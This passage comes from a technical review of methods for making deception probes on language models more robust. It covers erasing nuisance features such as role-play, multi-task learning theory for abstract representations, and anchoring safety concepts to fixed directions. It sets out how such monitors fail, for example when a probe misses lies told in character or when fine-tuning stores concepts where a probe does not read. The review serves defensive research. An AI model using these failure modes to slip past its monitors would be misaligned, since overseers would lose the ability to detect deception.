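
plus terms that keep the weights small. Labels for the auxiliary tasks are cheap, because whoever builds the dataset knows which prompts contain a character and which topic each question is about. Developers can also fit the auxiliary probes on ordinary transcripts that contain no lies at all. This satisfies the condition from the worked example with faces, that the auxiliary data must contain information the principal data lacks.

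No deception probe published in 2025 or 2026 appears to use such a penalty. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) comes closest. It fitted probes for several concepts separately, then used the Gram–Schmidt procedure to subtract each direction's overlap with the earlier ones. Afterwards, the largest cosine between any two directions was 0.069, where 0 means a right angle. The paper concludes that the model itself keeps the concepts separate, but Gram–Schmidt is designed to produce right angles, so measuring the angles afterwards can't establish that.

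There may be a practical reason nobody has used the penalty. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of concept directions in image models, warns that penalising overlap may not work well in spaces with thousands of dimensions, because they contain an enormous number of nearly orthogonal directions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. A lie probe can therefore be almost orthogonal to the role-play probe before any penalty is applied and still respond strongly to role-play.

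This can happen because role-play probably changes the activations in many ways at once. The role-play probe needs only one combination of these changes to detect role-play, and the penalty covers only that combination. *Probing the Probes* suggests that the penalty would need many concept directions, trained together, to constrain the solution enough. For a lie probe, that might mean dozens of auxiliary tasks instead of three.

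### Two ways to remove a nuisance feature

Fairness researchers have worked on a similar problem for longer. For example, they try to make a program that sorts CVs ignore the applicant's gender by removing gender from the representation before the program uses it. If the same methods could remove information about role-play from a model's activations, a lie probe could not rely on that information.

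In adversarial training, one network, the adversary, learns to predict the nuisance feature from the representation. A second network produces the representation and learns to do its main task well while making the adversary fail. In practice, the adversary's error signal passes back into the second network with its sign reversed, so each update that would have helped the adversary hurts it instead. Researchers could train a small extra layer on top of a fixed language model's activations in this way.

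*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested the method on tweets. By the end of training, the adversary was right about half the time, which is chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a fresh classifier, of the same design as the adversary, to predict the same attribute. The table gives the fresh classifier's accuracy with and without adversarial training.

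| Principal task | Attribute | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's failure showed only that this adversary could no longer detect the attributes. Larger adversaries, heavier weights and groups of adversaries all helped somewhat, but none removed the attributes completely.

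This result is serious for fairness or privacy, where any recoverable trace is a problem. For a monitor, it doesn't matter if some other classifier could find role-play in the activations, as long as the lie probe doesn't respond to it.

The results of Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, are more damaging to a monitor. They studied adversarial training and also a method that fits a linear probe for the unwanted concept, deletes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats. They proved that the probe is likely to mix in other features, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. A small example shows how. Suppose the first activation encodes role-play and the second encodes lying:

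| Response | Activations |
|---|---|
| Role-played lie | (1, 1) |
| Role-played honest answer | (3, −1) |
| Ordinary lie | (−3, 1) |
| Ordinary honest answer | (−1, −1) |

A role-play probe with weights (1, 0) classifies all four cases correctly, and the nearest cases are a distance of 1 from its boundary. Weights of (0.71, 0.71) also classify all four correctly, and the nearest cases are 1.41 away. Standard training favours the wider margin, so the fitted role-play probe gives lying as much weight as role-play, although the two are uncorrelated across the four cases. They are correlated only in the two cases nearest the boundary, but those cases determine the margin.

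If researchers delete that direction, a lie probe can use only the direction (−1, 1), which gives the role-played lie and the ordinary honest answer the same score, 0. A strong orthogonality penalty against the fitted role-play probe would have the same effect, so the 2012 method has this problem too.

Kumar and colleagues saw the same thing in real text classifiers. They started with classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so a good removal method should not have changed them. On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, repeated deletion reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance whenever the concept and the label were correlated. Adversarial training did less damage, but it made the classifier start using the concept.

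The later paper *LEACE* (2023) introduced a formula that removes a concept without a fitted probe. It makes the concept's covariance with every activation zero while changing the activations as little as possible. For a concept with two values, such as role-play or no role-play, both groups then have the same average activations, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess on the data used to fit the formula.

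In the example, the role-played answers average (2, 0) and the ordinary ones (−2, 0). They differ only in the first activation, so the formula leaves a linear probe with only the second, which is what a lie detector should use. The formula also works for the encoding in the face example, where the second input was the sum of muscle position and face width, because it uses the direction in which a nuisance feature moves the inputs. That direction can differ from the weights that best predict the feature. Changing the width alone moves the inputs along (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the correct emotion weights of (1, 0), whereas the identity predictor's weights were (−1, 1), and penalising overlap with them did harm.

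Erasing a concept in this way and then fitting a new lie probe is equivalent to fitting the probe with its weights constrained to be orthogonal to the difference in averages, which is close to using an orthogonality penalty with a very large λ. This follows from a theorem in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025). If two methods erase the same directions, a linear classifier refitted without a weight penalty makes the same predictions after either one. The paper's own method also preserves the covariance between the activations and the main task. That can help when the model's later layers are fixed or when the new classifier has a weight penalty, but otherwise it doesn't improve a lie probe.

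Nonlinear classifiers can still detect a concept after linear erasure, and stronger erasure methods have had mixed results. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tested formulas that also remove quadratic information, and all of them backfired, while LEACE worked reliably. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) made some progress. On short biographies, fresh nonlinear classifiers identified the subject's gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy after erasure, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender, and could still identify the profession about three-quarters of the time. On two other datasets, the classifiers' accuracy stayed within about seven percentage points of the baseline. A linear lie probe doesn't need the extra protection of nonlinear erasure, but the larger probes that performed best in Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests might.

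### When lies and role-play go together

All of these methods have a problem if most lies occur in role-play. Suppose that 80% of role-played answers are lies, compared with 20% of ordinary answers. A perfect lie score, 1 for lies and 0 for honest answers, averages 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. Erasing role-play requires every linear score to have the same average in both groups, so it rules out the perfect score, even though that score depends only on whether an answer is a lie.

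One way to meet the requirement is to subtract 0.6 from every role-played answer:

| Response | Perfect score | Score with equal averages |
|---|---|---|
| Role-played lie | 1 | 0.4 |
| Role-played honest answer | 0 | −0.6 |
| Ordinary lie | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary honest answer | 0 | 0 |

The gap between a role-played lie and an ordinary honest answer shrinks from 1 to 0.4. If half the data is role-play, 64% of all pairs of a lie and an honest answer are of this kind, so they largely determine the AUROC.

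*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result. If the principal label and the nuisance feature are associated, erasing the nuisance feature across the whole dataset must either remove the linear signal for the principal task or leave a trace of the nuisance feature among cases with the same label. The paper also derives an approximate formula for the loss in performance. For this example, with a probe that starts at an AUROC of 0.95 for every kind of pair, the formula predicts a fall to about 0.82. As the association approaches 100%, the probe's performance on the most common comparisons approaches chance.

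Their main test used 19,237 chest X-rays. The principal task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the nuisance feature was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat one. Lungs had collapsed in about 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE removed the tube feature, the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. The AUROC of a small neural network fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, which means much of the information remained in a nonlinear form. In tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly associated, the drop in performance was small on average and grew with the strength of the association.

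He and colleagues recovered most of the loss by changing what they erased. They compared images with and without a tube separately among collapsed lungs and among healthy ones, rather than across all images, and removed the differences they found. This brought the linear probe back to 0.865. The corresponding step for lies would be to compare role-played lies with ordinary lies, and role-played honest answers with ordinary honest ones. The 80% figure would then cause no problem, because lying doesn't vary within either comparison.

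The method needs examples of all four combinations. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so the estimates for that group were rough. The method has also not been tested on lies, which could be harder to separate from role-play than a collapsed lung is from a tube. If a model deceives people partly by adopting a deceptive character, it might use the same features for lying and role-play.

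Whether a probe should ignore role-play depends on what counts as a lie. von Klinski and colleagues measure lies against what the model says as its normal assistant self, so a flat-earther character who denies that the Earth is round is lying. They chose this definition for safety, since users see the same false claim whatever the model's reason for making it. Under this definition, role-play is only a setting in which lies occur, and a probe should ignore it. Natarajan and colleagues, however, point out that developers would prefer not to flag harmless role-play. If such role-play doesn't count as lying, the probe has to detect whether the model is role-playing, and making it orthogonal to role-play would be a mistake.

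### Changing the data instead

The most successful repair so far changes the probe's training data instead of using a penalty or erasure. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a linear probe on true and false facts, plus questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. On those questions the obedient answer is false, so the probe can't use obedience as a substitute for honesty. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe scored 0.976 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt, and 1.000 on each of the three nuisance tests. It scored at least 0.900 on the character data for all three models.

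The perfect scores are unsurprising because the researchers designed the training data around those nuisance features. The result on characters is better evidence, although truth conflicts with obedience there too. Other nuisance features probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three nuisance tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on answers that followed the same character prompt.

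Auxiliary tasks are therefore most useful where better-designed data is hard to make. For example, developers can't get spontaneous lies by ordering a model to give wrong answers, so they may have only a handful of real cases alongside thousands of honest transcripts.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied this situation in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, using datasets of lies told under pressure and spam emails. With one to ten positive examples, adding hundreds of honest answers or ordinary emails raised the AUROC by about 0.05 compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain was below 0.01. Adding honest transcripts is another easy alternative to auxiliary tasks, and it helps in the same conditions.

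They also had a language model write extra spam based on the real examples. Doubling the examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Increasing them ten or twenty times made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text. Synthetic lies could introduce a new nuisance feature in the same way.

Developers could also use honest transcripts to keep a lie probe from responding to role-play, though no one seems to have tried this with lies. They would compare honest answers given in character with honest answers given normally, and make the probe orthogonal to the difference. Since none of these answers is a lie, the difference can't contain the signal that separates lies from honest answers in the data, however often lies and role-play occur together elsewhere. This would supply half of the comparison that He and colleagues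 recommend. It would work only if role-play changes a model's activations in roughly the same way when the model is lying as when it is honest. Checking that requires at least a few real examples of role-played and ordinary lies.

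## Which auxiliary tasks shape a model's features

In the approaches so far, developers keep the language model fixed and try to fit a better probe. They could instead fine-tune the model on auxiliary tasks. Labelled lies are scarce, so most of these tasks would have to be about something other than lying. The model would then need to learn to represent a latent variable in a form that a linear probe can read, even though no task trains it to predict that variable directly. Small networks do learn such representations when trained on the right tasks, and there is a theorem about which tasks are enough.

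### Features that carry over to new cases

A lie probe is not much use if it works only in the setting where developers fitted it. Neuroscientists call the representation of a variable *abstract* if a linear decoder fitted on one half of the possible cases also works on the other half. Suppose berries vary in colour and shape. The representation of colour is abstract if a decoder that learns to separate red berries from blue ones using only round berries can also separate long berries by colour.

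*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) measures this with the angle between two arrows. For lies, the first arrow would run from the average activations of honest answers to the average activations of lies, using only ordinary conversations. The second would be drawn the same way, using only role-play. The measure, α, is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

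Yang and colleagues also worked out how often a probe fitted in one setting makes mistakes in the other. If the probe's scores roughly follow a normal distribution, its error rate is about

Φ(−αd / 2σ)

where d is the length of the arrow in the new setting, σ is the standard deviation of the scores there among answers of the same kind, and Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table takes d = 4σ and assumes that someone resets the probe's threshold for the new setting.

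| α | Error rate in the new setting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 84% |

The probe can work even if the arrows don't match exactly. At α = 0.5, they are 60 degrees apart, and the probe is still right 84% of the time. A negative α would explain why Moustafa and colleagues' linear probe did much worse than guessing in one scenario.

### Learning variables that no task names

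*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) tested whether ordinary training can produce such representations. Each case in the main experiment had five latent variables. A first network scrambled their values into 500 activations, about 4% of which were active in any one case. These activations still contained the information, and a linear decoder could learn to answer random yes-or-no questions from them. But a decoder fitted on half of the cases did much worse on the other half.

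A second network received these activations and learned several yes-or-no tasks at once. For each task, Johnston and Fusi drew a random flat boundary through the space of the five variables, and the network had to classify which side each case was on. A typical task therefore depended on a mixture of all five variables, and no task required the network to output the value of any single variable.

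After training, they examined the last layer before the outputs with a linear classifier for a new yes-or-no question and a linear decoder for the actual values of the five variables. They fitted each on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

With a single training task, the layer kept little beyond the answer to that task. With eight tasks, the new classifier was right on more than 90% of the unfamiliar half, where guessing would give 50%. With nine, the decoder's r² passed 0.8, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The decoder's result is more surprising, because the training labels only showed which side of a boundary each case was on, yet the network had learned how far along each variable it was.

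The result held when the tasks were less informative, although the network then needed more of them:

| Training tasks | Tasks needed for 90% accuracy | Tasks needed for r² of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random boundaries | 8 | 9 |
| Boundaries off centre, so one answer is more common | 9 | 9 |
| Labels for each task in only half of the space | 14 | 14 |
| A label for only one task in each case | 11 | 14 |

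Johnston and Fusi explain this by counting dimensions. The same five latent variables determine the answers to all fifteen tasks. Training strengthens the part of the activations that predicts the answers, and that part has roughly as many dimensions as there are tasks or latent variables, whichever is fewer. Once there are more tasks than variables, the network can compute every answer from a summary of about five dimensions, such as the latent variables themselves.

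To check this, they tried tasks whose answers had no common structure. For these grid tasks, they cut the range of each variable into two or three parts, which divides the space into 32 or 243 cells, and labelled each cell yes or no at random. The answer to one grid task gives almost no information about the answer to another. Networks trained only on grid tasks did not develop a strongly abstract representation of the variables, and finer grids made the representation less abstract.

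Grid tasks do depend on the latent variables, since moving a case along any of them can change the answer. So a task's answers must not only depend on a variable but also change with it in a fairly orderly way. The boundary need not be flat, since gently curved boundaries also gave abstract representations.

Unhelpful tasks did only moderate harm. Networks that learned 15 tasks with flat boundaries kept a strongly abstract representation even when they also learned more than 45 grid tasks. Developers may therefore be able to combine useful auxiliary tasks with much more training on other tasks.

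Johnston and Fusi also expect a model to form abstract representations of only the variables that its tasks use. If the tasks depend on three of five variables, the other two should remain in the activations, but in a tangled form. Developers could then fit a probe that scores well on one of the tangled variables but fails in a new setting.

### Why accurate answers require the variables

These experiments leave open whether a network could do equally well with a separate trick for each task. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, proved that under certain conditions it can't avoid representing the latent variables. In their setting, each task has a task vector, a list of weights with one weight for each variable. Multiplying the variables by their weights and adding up gives a score, and the right answer is yes if the score is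 above a threshold. The theorem has four main conditions:

1. The network is an optimal classifier, which means that for every task it outputs the correct probability of a yes, given what it has observed.
2. The observations are noisy.
3. The task boundaries are linear in the latent variables. The inputs may scramble the variables in complicated ways, as long as different values never produce the same input.
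4. The task vectors span the latent space. In other words, any list of weights can be made by adding and subtracting multiples of them, which takes at least as many tasks as there are variables.

The activations of any network that meets these conditions must encode the best available estimate of every latent variable. If the network's outputs pass through a sigmoid, which turns a number into a probability, a linear decoder can approximately recover those estimates. If the boundaries are random and there are many more tasks than variables, the directions for different variables are also at right angles to each other.

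### Recovering a speaker's belief

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network reads stories in which someone tells a group of travellers that a bridge is safe. There are three latent variables: x1 is how good the weather is, x2 is how eager the speaker is to travel, and s is how strongly the speaker believes the statement. If s is negative, the speaker is lying. The network answers three questions, none of which is about honesty, and all the thresholds are zero.

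| Question | Task vector | Probability of yes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the weather good? | (1, 0, 0) | 84% | 0.2 |
| Does the speaker set out? | (1, 1, 0) | 64% | 0.1 |
| Does the speaker cross the bridge? | (0, 1, 1) | 86% | 0.3 |

The first step of the proof is to recover the scores from the probabilities. Suppose the network has one observation of each variable, with noise of standard deviation 0.2. A score of 0.2 on the weather question is then one standard deviation above the threshold, which gives a probability of Φ(1), or 84%. The scores on the other two questions are each the sum of two noisy variables, so the standard deviation of their noise is about 0.28. A score of 0.1 then gives 64%, and a score of 0.3 gives 86%. Anyone who knows the noise level can reverse this calculation.

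The second step is to solve for the variables. The first score gives x1 = 0.2. The second gives x1 + x2 = 0.1, so x2 = −0.1. The third gives x2 + s = 0.3, so s = 0.4, and the speaker believes the bridge is safe. Vafidis and colleagues compare this to finding a phone's position from its distances to several cell towers.

With only the first two questions, s could have any value. A speaker with s = 0.4 and a liar with s = −0.4 would lead to the same answers, so the network could ignore the difference and still be optimal. A hundred more questions about the weather and the speaker's eagerness wouldn't change this, because their task vectors would all have a zero in the third place.

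The bridge question isn't enough alone either, because x2 + s = 0.3 fits both a reluctant speaker who believes the bridge is safe (x2 = −0.1, s = 0.4) and an eager one who doesn't (x2 = 0.5, s = −0.2). We can distinguish these cases with the other two questions. The task vectors satisfy (0, 1, 1) − (1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 1), so s is the third score minus the second plus the first.

This also explains why a linear probe can find s. The network computes each probability by applying a sigmoid to a weighted sum of its activations. The sigmoid has nearly the same shape as Φ, so each weighted sum is nearly proportional to the corresponding score. Adding and subtracting suitably scaled versions of the three sums gives another weighted sum of the activations, which is a linear probe for belief.

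None of the auxiliary tasks therefore has to be about honesty, but the answers to at least one of them must depend on the variable the monitor needs. The questions about the weather and about setting out are unrelated to belief in the strict sense, since their vectors are orthogonal to (0, 0, 1). Such tasks can't be relied on to create a representation of belief, but once another task has created one, they might still help by separating belief from eagerness, much as the identity tasks helped to separate emotion from face shape in the 2012 experiments.

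An unrelated task may also preserve a variable as a by-product. For example, Schwartz and colleagues' identity network kept a good deal of information about expression. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it gives only sufficient conditions.

Noise seems to be necessary for the guarantee, because without it an optimal network would answer yes to all three questions with complete certainty. Its probabilities would then contain no information about the size of the scores, and the proof would fail at the first step. In practice, noise seems to be helpful but not always necessary, since Johnston and Fusi's networks learned abstract representations from inputs without noise.

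Real networks are not optimal classifiers, but the result still holds approximately for them. If the errors on different tasks are independent and average to zero, the error in the recovered variables falls roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so quadrupling the number of tasks halves the error. Errors shared by many tasks would not average out this way.

### Tests in small networks

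Vafidis and colleagues tested the theorem on small recurrent networks, which update their activations as each observation arrives. Each network received 20 noisy, scrambled observations of a case and then answered all of its questions. In the experiments with two latent variables, the researchers fitted a linear decoder on three quarters of the latent space and tested it on the remaining quarter. The median r² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 for a decoder fitted on all four quarters.

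In experiments with more variables, decoders did badly when there were fewer tasks than variables, and better when there were at least as many. Transformers were nearly perfect once the number of tasks equaled the number of variables, and their directions were already nearly at right angles to each other. These transformers had the GPT-2 design but only one layer and 64 activations, and their inputs were lists of numbers, not text.

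More noise during training made the features easier for decoders to read but reduced accuracy on the tasks to just over 90%, which is another reason to be cautious about premise 6.

Another test is relevant to the problem of lies that occur mostly in role-play. The researchers made two latent variables rise and fall together in the training data, then tested the decoder on all combinations. With 24 tasks, the decoder still worked very well at a correlation of 0.97, and its performance dropped sharply only at a perfect correlation. A strong association was much more of a problem for linear erasure in He and colleagues' X-rays. At least in a case this simple, training a network on tasks that treat two variables differently may keep its representations of them separate even when very few examples break the pattern.

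How the network receives its tasks also matters. Vafidis and colleagues trained a recurrent network on two tasks that together span a two-dimensional latent space, but gave it one task at a time, with a signal for which task to do. The network learned a separate solution for each task, and a decoder could no longer recover the two variables. Johnston and Fusi also tried giving their network a label for only one task in each case, and that worked. The results probably differ because Johnston and Fusi's network had to produce every answer each time, with no signal for which one would be scored.

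Fine-tuning examples for language models usually contain one question each, which looks more like the version that failed. Putting the question after the story might help. A standard language model computes its activations for a passage before it processes what follows, so the question can't affect which variables the model ignores while processing the story, though it could if it came first. But the model can also work out the answer from the story once it reaches the question, so this order doesn't guarantee that the story's own activations contain the speaker's belief in a readable form. Neither team tested this in a language model.

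In an earlier study, *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021) used images and more irregular tasks. They took three collections of computer-generated or laboratory images with known latent variables, such as an object's position and size. For each collection, they created ten tasks by feeding the variables into ten randomly weighted networks, then trained an image network to predict all ten outputs. They compared it with networks trained on one task each and with an untrained network.

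The multi-task networks nearly always scored better on four standard measures of disentanglement, which is roughly how well a network represents different latent variables separately. Their features also retained more information. A decoder could reconstruct sharp images from them, but only blurry ones from a single-task network's features. Giving each task its own output stage worked better than sharing one across all ten.

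This supports the idea that varied tasks make a network keep more latent variables, even when those tasks are far from linear. It is weaker evidence about probes. One of the four measures, for instance, gives a higher score to networks that store each variable in a single activation, which a linear probe doesn't need. None of the four measures tests whether a decoder works on kinds of cases it wasn't fitted on.

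Maziarka and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether features that separate the variables help a network learn the ten tasks, and found no clear answer. Networks given the true latent variables had the lowest error on two of the image collections and the highest on the third. Even perfectly separated variables don't always make a task easier to learn, so developers can't assume that training for accuracy will favour features that separate them.

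### What changes in a pretrained model

Developers who fine-tune a language model may not need to build a representation of belief from scratch. Predicting the next words of a story often requires some idea of what a character believes, so pretraining already contains many tasks like the bridge question. Vafidis and colleagues think next-token prediction fits their framework, though they leave this for future work. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) offers some support from simpler variables. In documents where the language and the topic changed independently, pretrained models kept the two approximately separate, although their directions overlapped. This doesn't show that the models do the same for a speaker's beliefs.

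The deception probes discussed earlier suggest that the difficulty may have more to do with how a model represents information than with whether the information is present. Natarajan and colleagues' probes did very well when trained on the scenario they were tested on, but often did badly when trained on other scenarios. This could be because the model's representation of lying is tangled, or because the probes relied on quirks of each dataset.

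Auxiliary tasks might make a tangled representation more abstract. Johnston and Fusi tested a similar idea on pictures of chairs and simple shapes. They first passed the pictures through a network already trained to recognise objects, whose features did not represent variables such as position abstractly. Then they trained a small network on top of it with yes-or-no tasks about these variables, and the small network's representation was abstract. It remained fully abstract for shapes left out of training. For chairs left out of training, new classifications generalised but estimates of exact values did not. The original network stayed frozen, so only the new layers learned, whereas fine-tuning a language model changes the features that the rest of the model uses.

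How well this can work may depend on the features that a model starts with. To study this, Yang and colleagues split the effect of a variable into two parts. For lies, one part of the difference from honest answers would be the same in ordinary conversation and in role-play, and the other would reverse between them. The strength of the reversing part relative to the steady part is ν. In a simple linear network, training ends with

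α = (1 − √(νx·νy)) / (1 + √(νx·νy))

where νx describes the inputs and νy describes the answers that the network learns to give. If νx is 1 and νy is 0.25, α is only 0.33. If the answers contain no reversing part, so that νy is 0, α is 1 however badly arranged the inputs are. Good enough tasks can therefore make up for bad inputs in a linear network.

That is not true of networks with ReLU, a common step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Even when νy is 0, α reaches 1 only if νx is at most 1. As νx grows past 1, α falls and eventually approaches −1, which would make a transferred probe wrong most of the time. Yang and colleagues derived this for very wide networks with two layers and two latent variables. If it also holds for the later layers of a language model, whose inputs are features from pretraining, auxiliary tasks will work much better on some models than on others.

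In a small experiment on a language model, a version of Google's Gemma 4, they bypassed the nonlinear step just before where they read the activations. This raised α for all 18 concepts they tested, each a contrast between words in two languages, and improved probe accuracy by about one percentage point on average.

A network's design can also help to separate variables. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) tested networks that had to pass information through several groups of units, where the units in each group compete and one wins. The data had five latent variables, each with a fixed set of categories. In one version of the test, four of five networks learned the tasks perfectly, and all four recovered the variables. Belief and role-play might suit this design, since they are often closer to categories than to quantities,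 but developers would have to add the bottleneck to their language model.

Fine-tuning raises a further problem, which appears in an experiment with small transformers. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained them on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle that three of them form. The training data identified the cities by code numbers and included the answers to the questions, but no coordinates. A linear probe could still read the coordinates from most of the models trained on a single kind of question. Each query named its task first, much like the signal that led to separate solutions in Vafidis and colleagues' recurrent network. Park's models may have avoided separate solutions because each city appeared in many queries alongside different cities, so even one task placed many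 constraints on its position.

In a model trained on all seven tasks, the main pattern of variation in the activations resembled a world map. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned this model on questions that included them. Fine-tuning on questions about angles also made the model better at using the new cities in the other tasks, but after fine-tuning on questions about distances, it could use them only for distances.

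Distance questions also interfered with other tasks. When Park fine-tuned the model on two tasks together, pairs that included distance generally did worse than the better of the two tasks did alone. Park also fitted a probe on 4,000 of the real cities and used it to locate the invented ones. Its errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning had included distances. A model trained with the invented cities from the start represented them as well as any others, so their locations weren't the problem.

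Fine-tuning on questions about the distance between cities apparently stored the new cities in directions that the existing probe didn't read, even though distance depends on the cities' coordinates. The same could happen to a lie probe if developers fine-tune a model on questions that depend on belief. They could check by fitting a probe on situations the model already knew and testing it on situations it learned about only during fine-tuning.

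Park found that models trained only on distances had representations unlike those of models trained on the other tasks, and that tasks with similar representations tended to help each other more during fine-tuning. Unusual representations may therefore be a warning sign, but the evidence is a correlation in small models with synthetic data, and Park doesn't claim that making the representations more similar would fix the problem. Training a large language model from scratch on every candidate task would be too expensive, so developers would have to look for the sign in much smaller models and hope that it carries over.

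## Giving a safety concept a fixed place in the model

In Park's experiment, fine-tuning stored the new cities in directions that the existing probe didn't read. Developers could try to avoid this by choosing in advance where the model should represent a concept such as deception, adding a training objective that puts it there, and building the monitor to read that location. The location could be a direction in the activations, a unit that the model's predictions pass through, or a set of weights.

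Like the 2012 method, these objectives separate what the model learns, here by reserving one part of the model for the safety concept and leaving the rest for other things. But they train on the safety concept itself, so they are not unrelated tasks. Developers again need labelled examples of deception, though perhaps not many.

### Anchoring a concept to a direction

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested the idea on colours. They trained autoencoders, networks that encode an input as a short list of numbers and then reconstruct the input from the list. Each input was a colour, and they wanted the network to represent red along the first of four numbers. Training minimised

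‖x − y‖² + λ₁·average[(zᵢ·zⱼ)¹⁰⁰] + λ₂·(1 − z·v)

where x is the colour, y is the reconstruction, z is the encoded colour and v is the chosen direction, (1, 0, 0, 0). The network rescales every z to length 1, so z·v is the cosine of the angle between them.

The separation term, in the middle, compares pairs of colours to stop them from bunching together. Its high power limits its effect to near-duplicates. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, but one with a cosine of 0.9 contributes less than 0.0001.

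The anchor term applies only to examples labelled "red". If encodings had two numbers instead of four, (3, 4) would be rescaled to (0.6, 0.8). Its anchor loss would be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, falling to zero at (1, 0). Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples had the label, and the labelling was deliberately noisy. That was enough because the network encodes similar colours in similar ways, so the unlabelled reds moved with the labelled ones. In the main test, about 108 further labels drew vivid colours towards the first two numbers.

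Fraser and Wielopolski then removed red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the part of z that lies along v and leaves the weights unchanged. Deletion permanently sets the weights into and out of the first number to zero. The table shows how much each method increased the reconstruction error, which was 0.00 for every colour beforehand. For comparison, a network that always output mid-grey would have an error of 0.25 on red.

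| Colour | Suppression | Deletion | Suppression, with repulsion | Deletion, with repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Purple | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Deleting red's dimension also destroyed cyan, apparently because the network had encoded cyan, red's opposite, at the negative end of the same dimension. The last two columns come from a network that represents each example with five numbers and was trained with added repulsion terms, such as max(0, z·v), which push *every* example away from red's place. Training emphasised repulsion at first to clear the dimension, and the anchor term then moved red back in.

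These are the most selective networks among the best of 60 training runs for each design. Every run put red in its fixed place, but deletion removed it much more cleanly in some runs than in others.

A concept can therefore lie along exactly the direction developers chose while something else uses the same direction. A monitor that checked only whether reds scored high along v would have passed both networks. This does little harm for colours, since no colour is both red and cyan, but a piece of text can have many properties at once. If deception added 0.8 to the score along its direction, and cautious wording had settled at the other end and subtracted 0.8, a cautiously worded lie would score 0.

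Rescaling to length 1 can also lower a concept's score when other anchored concepts are present. If developers also anchored role-play, at a right angle to deception, it would be an unrelated task in the strict sense, with the right angle fixed in advance instead of encouraged by a penalty. Both anchor terms would then apply to a role-played lie, and their sum, (1 − z₁) + (1 − z₂), is lowest at z = (0.71, 0.71). An ordinary lie can score 1 for deception, but a role-played lie would score only 0.71. With four anchored concepts present at once, each would score 0.5. Fraser and Wielopolski expect that competing terms could make training harder as the number of anchored concepts grows.

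They have not tried the method on a language model. They suggest starting with one about the size of GPT-2, labelling whole passages and applying a weak anchor term to every token.

### Sending predictions through labelled concepts

A concept bottleneck model first estimates a set of named concepts and then makes its prediction from them. For example, it might identify a bird's wing colour and beak shape and use only these to name the species. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the bottleneck can discard information that the task needs but the concept list doesn't cover.

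The company Guide Labs has built a language model of this kind with eight billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced its release in February 2026, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. Between the model's last layer and its output, a concept module replaces the activations h with

k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 labelled concepts, and u is a similar sum for about three times as many unlabelled concepts, which the model learns by itself. The residual, ε, is the part of h that the concepts don't capture. Because the output stage is linear, the score for each possible token is exactly the sum of contributions from k, u and ε.

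To get the labels, the team had a language model tag millions of passages, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained a smaller model to label the whole training set. Each label marks only that a concept appears somewhere in a short chunk of text. The training loss therefore combines the concept's activations at each token into the probability that the concept appears at least once. If the activations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the probability is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.93, so one strong activation is enough to make it high.

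Another term, the independence loss, penalises covariance between k and u. It has a similar purpose to the 2012 orthogonality penalty.

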